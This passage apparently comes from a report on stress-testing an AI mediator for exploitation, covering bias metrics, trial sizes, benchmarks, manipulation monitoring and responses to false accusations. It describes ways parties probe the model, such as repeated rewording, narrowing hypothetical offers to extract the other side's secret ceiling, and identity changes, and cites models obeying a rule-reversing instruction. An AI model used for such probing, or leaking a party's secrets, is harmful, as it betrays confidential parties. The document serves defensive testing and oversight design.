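| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
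|---|---|---|
| Gain from wording | Share of exploiting players' assessments that are favourable, minus the same share for honest players | 60% − 50% = 10 points |
| Further gain from selective release | Share of exploiting players with at least one favourable assessment to publish, minus the share of their assessments that are favourable | 85% − 60% = 25 points |
| Gain in guessing the secret | Honest players' average error about B's ceiling, minus exploiting players' average error | 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 inspections |

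Blinding should reduce the gain from wording, while stored assessments and limits on requests should reduce the gain from selective release. That second gain should be zero if the operator returns the same stored assessment every time. The operator should also calculate it for honest players, to see how much a party could gain from repetition alone.

To judge how much of B's secret the mediator reveals, it helps to know how well A could guess it without a mediator. If all 27 ceilings left open by B's public offer are equally likely, A's best guess is 19, which is wrong by 6.7 on average. In the example, honest players reduced that average error to 5.0, so the mediator revealed something even to people who weren't probing. A useful mediator may have to reveal some information, but B should know the figure before it confides anything.

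Players may miss clues, so a separate model should also read each transcript and guess the ceiling. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, used this method on AI agents shopping for headphones. Some agents had a confidential budget in dollars. Others had no figure, only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. The guessing model saw only the conversation with the seller. Its guess rose by 21 cents for each extra dollar the customer would pay when the agent had a secret budget, and by a full dollar when the agent had only a description.

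Individual guesses were still rough, with an average error of $48 on values from $50 to $500. But the result held up (93 cents per dollar) when Alavi and Nozari deleted every personal detail from the transcripts, so the way the agents shopped must have revealed the customers' values. A mediator that knows B's political troubles but not its ceiling might reveal the ceiling in the same way.

### How many trials

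Suppose honest players get a favourable assessment 50% of the time and the operator wants to detect a rise to 60%. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. The number of independent trials needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

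where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. With 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 388 per group. Small effects are much more expensive to detect:

| Favourable rate, honest players | Favourable rate, exploiting players | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |

Paying 776 players, in two groups of 388, would cost less than $5,000 before fees at the rate Yang and Nyarko paid, which was at most six dollars each. An operator could reuse most of their set-up and change what earns the bonus. It should pay more than they did, though, and include some professional negotiators, because people with three dollars at stake won't try as hard as a foreign ministry would.

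The trials have to be independent, and 388 runs of the same dispute would not be. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of the combinations of question and model produced the same answer in all 33 draws. If answers about the same dispute have a correlation of 0.8, running each dispute ten times multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The operator would then need 3,182 runs per group, spread over 319 disputes, which is only 69 fewer disputes than if it ran each one once.

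Giving the same disputes to both groups helps more. If exploitation turns 14% of verdicts in the player's favour and 4% against, the rise is still ten points, but the operator needs only about 139 disputes to detect it. Writing that many realistic disputes is still a lot of work, so most operators will probably have to adapt published ones.

A mediator may be unsafe even if the test result isn't statistically significant. If both groups of 388 scored 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would still run from a loss of seven percentage points to a gain of seven. The operator should therefore decide before the test how large a gain it can tolerate, and pass the mediator only if the whole interval lies below that figure.

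### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a mediator favours the asker by 40 percentage points in a fifth of disputes and disfavours it by 10 points in the rest. Its average bias is zero, but A and B have only one dispute. If that dispute belongs to the fifth and A is the asker, A has a 40-point advantage.

Real models show a milder version of this. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked a model to compare pairs of political statements in both orders. In one study, the model had almost no average preference for the first or second statement (0.003 on a probability scale), yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so chance explains little of this. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation affect later judgements. The average shift was small (−0.054), but the model's most common answer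 changed in 15.3% of cases.

Rates also differ greatly between models, so an operator can't rely on a rate measured on a different mediator. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose between two summaries. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for one model and 53% for another.

The operator should therefore report the gain for each dispute as well as the average, and rerun the worst ones, because some will look bad only by chance. The tests should also include several disputes that closely resemble the one the AI is about to mediate.

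An attack can also look more effective than it is by chance. If the operator tries 20 useless wordings 50 times each, and each wording's true favourable rate is 50%, the best will score about 63% by chance. The operator should search for attacks on one set of disputes and measure the best one on another.

Even an honestly measured result is only a lower bound on what a delegation can gain. If the best attack anyone found gains ten points, a tactic nobody tried might gain far more. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories hardly affected models' decisions when the models had a clear rule to apply, and a search with three stronger kinds of story moved those decisions by only 0.6 percentage points. That is encouraging for a mediator with fixed questions. But seven of the eight models readily followed a one-line instruction that reversed the rule, a weakness that testing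 with stories alone would have missed.

The operator should give both parties the test results before talks begin, but not the wordings that swayed the mediator, because these would show the parties how to exploit it. The operator should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

### Existing simulations

Such a test can build on AgentMediation, a simulation introduced in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The simulation is based on 330 real civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. Models play the mediator and the parties, who state their claims, receive a proposed solution and bargain over it for up to five rounds. Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 of these mediations.

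In some mediations, one randomly chosen party was told to compete, which meant putting its own interests first and trying to dominate. The share of mediations in which every party accepted the outcome fell from 82% to 29%. When all the parties competed, it fell to 11%. An operator could test a mediator in a similar way, by instructing one party to exploit it.

But a competing party in AgentMediation only bargains hard. It has no instructions to manipulate the mediator, no private sessions in which to do so and no reward for a favourable assessment. The scores cover acceptance, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit, so a mediator could score very well by talking the weaker side into accepting the stronger side's terms. Fairness may also be a weak point, though the evidence is slight. Legal experts compared simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions written by human experts,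 on 18 aspects. The human versions did best on the mediator's awareness of fairness, where the legal experts preferred them in five disputes, preferred the simulation in two and saw no difference in the other 13.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a testbed that lets operators try their own mediator on six Harvard teaching cases. Among competing parties, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with a basic one and 10.7 with one designed around theories of mediation. Among parties that avoided conflict, agreement rose less with the theory-based mediator (13.3 points) than without any mediator (17.5). Operators can therefore use the testbed to find out when a mediator doesn't help.

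The simulations by Liu and colleagues can't show whether one party has exploited the mediator. Testing for that requires one exploiter facing an honest opponent, but all the parties in a simulation share the same style. The mediator also talks to everyone at once. The paper mentions the risk that an AI might favour some participants, but leaves studying it to future work.

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers 40 disputes based on real ones, including international conflicts, and keeps only those that models playing the parties failed to settle without a mediator. The best of the eight mediators tested closed about a third of the remaining gap between the parties. But the mediator sees only what every party can see, so the benchmark can't test whether it would leak one party's secrets to another.

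To turn any of these into a test of exploitation, an operator would have to add private sessions, a confidential limit for each party, a reward for the exploiting player and an honest player for comparison. The disputes and the software for running them, which are probably the most laborious part, already exist.

### Signs of manipulation during talks

Once real talks begin, the operator no longer has an honest comparison group and can only look for suspicious patterns. Each of these has an innocent explanation:

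| Sign | What A may be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical questions | Looking for a wording, or a lucky run, that gives the answer it wants | Several delegates ask without telling one another, or the capital wants confirmation |
| Hypothetical offers in a narrowing sequence, such as 17, 9, 13, 11 | Searching for B's ceiling | A is working out its own next offer, and bargaining naturally narrows |
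| Changing claims about who is asking | Testing whether identity affects the answer, or posing as B | A good lawyer rehearses the opponent's case |
| Requests for a quotable verdict ("In one sentence, is twenty fair?") | Collecting material for a press release | A delegate has to brief a busy minister |

A party's next move can help separate the two explanations. A delegation that wants confirmation may ask again even after a favorable answer, while one seeking an endorsement stops once it gets one. A party exploring a deal tends to vary the notice period and compensation along with the number of inspections, while one looking for an upper limit changes only the number of inspections and keeps choosing the middle of the remaining range.

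Experienced human mediators also misjudge intentions. For a study presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators with an average of 13.6 years' experience. One thought a session with a married couple had gone quite well until the husband messaged her that his wife was verbally abusive, which she said she wouldn't have noticed otherwise. The researchers also warn that software may mistake the abuser for the victim, because an abuser can seem calm and rational while the victim seems incoherent or hostile. Similarly, a skilled delegation can probe without showing any of the signs in the table, while a disorganised but honest one can show all of them.

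Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 private sessions involve manipulation, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 manipulative sessions and 49 honest ones, so only 27% of its alarms will be correct. An honest delegation that holds 40 sessions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. (All these rates are invented, since nobody appears to have measured how often parties manipulate a mediator model.)

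A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 87%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. They usually won't be, because one innocent cause can produce several suspicious behaviors. For example, a nervous delegation with a demanding government at home will repeat its questions, test many hypothetical offers and ask for short summaries.

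### Who may read the logs

Somebody has to look into the alarms, but the logs contain exactly what the parties wanted to keep from each other.

A joint panel with members from both delegations would have the most credibility, but it can't examine private sessions while the talks continue, because A's members could then read what B had confided. It can safely approve the monitoring rules beforehand and review the formal assessments, which both sides see anyway.

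A neutral human mediator can read everything and understand the context. One divorce mediator in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' study imagined that in the future she would review transcripts of AI-led sessions, and the parties would call her in only if there was a problem. But a person who has read both sides' secrets can leak them in the next meeting, and few people could carefully read every session of a long negotiation.

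An automated monitor that reports only counts ("four repeated questions this week") exposes the least of the conversations. The operator could run it in sealed hardware to keep its own staff from reading them. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which AI agents negotiate over an invention inside a protected environment that hides the raw data from everyone outside, including the buyer. The paper acknowledges that such hardware isn't perfectly secure.

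Counts can also leak confidential information. If the monitor raised an alarm only when A's questions came close to B's real ceiling, A could find the ceiling by watching for alarms. The monitor's rules must therefore depend only on the questions, like the refusal rules that limit what the mediator discloses. The monitor should also report at fixed times, since B could infer from an overnight jump in the count that something is worrying A.

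The most workable arrangement probably combines the three. The monitor counts, a neutral person reads only the flagged passages, and the joint panel sees the totals. The monitor should help that person with a narrow task, not judge anybody's motives. Garcia Ayala and colleagues similarly suggest, about their own imagined agents, that software might better answer requests such as "Show me any evidence of coercion or lack thereof". For the two states, the neutral person could ask to see every question about the number of inspections, in order, with the mediator's replies.

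### Responding to suspected manipulation

If only 27% of alarms are correct, there are about 2.7 false alarms for every correct one. A response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 2.7 times as much harm when the alarm is correct as it causes when the alarm is false. Mild responses easily meet this condition, but severe ones need much better evidence that manipulation is occurring.

The mildest response to suspected manipulation is to restate the question neutrally and answer that version. The mediator can do this automatically because it accuses nobody and barely inconveniences an honest party. If a party repeats a question, the mediator can also point out that it has already answered and repeat its earlier reply.

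If the pattern continues, the neutral person can speak privately to someone senior in the delegation. A business mediator in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' study does something similar when a lawyer has come to posture. He turns to the chief executive or finance director, if they are in the room, and tries to keep the lawyer in the background without a confrontation. Speaking to a senior delegate may not work in talks between states, because the ambassador may be following orders, but it gives an honest delegation a chance to explain itself.

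A public misquotation needs a faster and firmer response, because the evidence is public and each news report adds to the harm. The operator can publish the correction that both sides approved when they agreed on the rules for quotation, without deciding whether the misquotation was deliberate.

Notifying B is much more serious, because B may walk out and even a brief notice can reveal what A was asking about. The operator should notify B only after a person has reviewed the evidence and A has had a chance to reply, and the notice should say which rule A broke without describing the session. The exception is when the mediator has probably revealed B's ceiling. B then needs to know quickly, whether or not anyone meant to extract it, because B may be about to make an offer assuming the number is still secret.

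Suspending private sessions stops the probing but also removes the safest place for the parties to admit a weakness. Suspending them only for A makes the operator seem to take B's side, while suspending them for both punishes B for what A did. The operator could instead suspend private questions on one subject, such as the number of inspections, and still allow them on other subjects.

### False accusations

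A party can also exploit the safeguards. Suppose the mediator finds that six inspections are too few. B can claim that A manipulated the mediator, or that the model is sycophantic, and cite published research as support. The operator can't easily rebut this, because the proof may be in A's private sessions.

An accusation of bias can damage a mediation even if it is false. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a mediation between a group of Central American students and a group of Armenian students. A junior mediator who shared the Central American students' background began exchanging Spanish slang with them and telling them off. The senior mediator trusted his colleague's intentions, but the Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled.

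An accusation should trigger a check while the talks continue. If it automatically suspended the mediator, any party could stop the talks whenever it disliked an assessment. But an operator that dismissed every accusation as tactical would miss the true ones, and B has good reason to worry about a model that talks to A in private.

A neutral technical body, not the operator, can quickly check a formal assessment by running the agreed question again on the blinded facts, in both orders, and publishing how often the verdict changed. B doesn't have to trust anyone's account of A's sessions, because nothing from them enters the assessment. If B says the statement of facts was slanted, it has to name the missing or false fact, which the neutral body can then add or correct before another run. If B disputes the verdict itself, the body should also try a different model, in case the first is consistently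 biased.

Tactical complaints are easier to recognise if both parties can inspect the test results and object to the model before the talks, when neither knows whom it will favour. A party that accepted a known error rate and complains about it only after losing an assessment will be less convincing. Complaints based on new evidence, such as a leaked transcript, should still be considered.

The parties should also name a human mediator in advance who can take over if either side loses confidence in the model. B would then gain less by discrediting the model, because the talks would continue without it. The human mediator should receive a party's private transcripts only if that party agrees.
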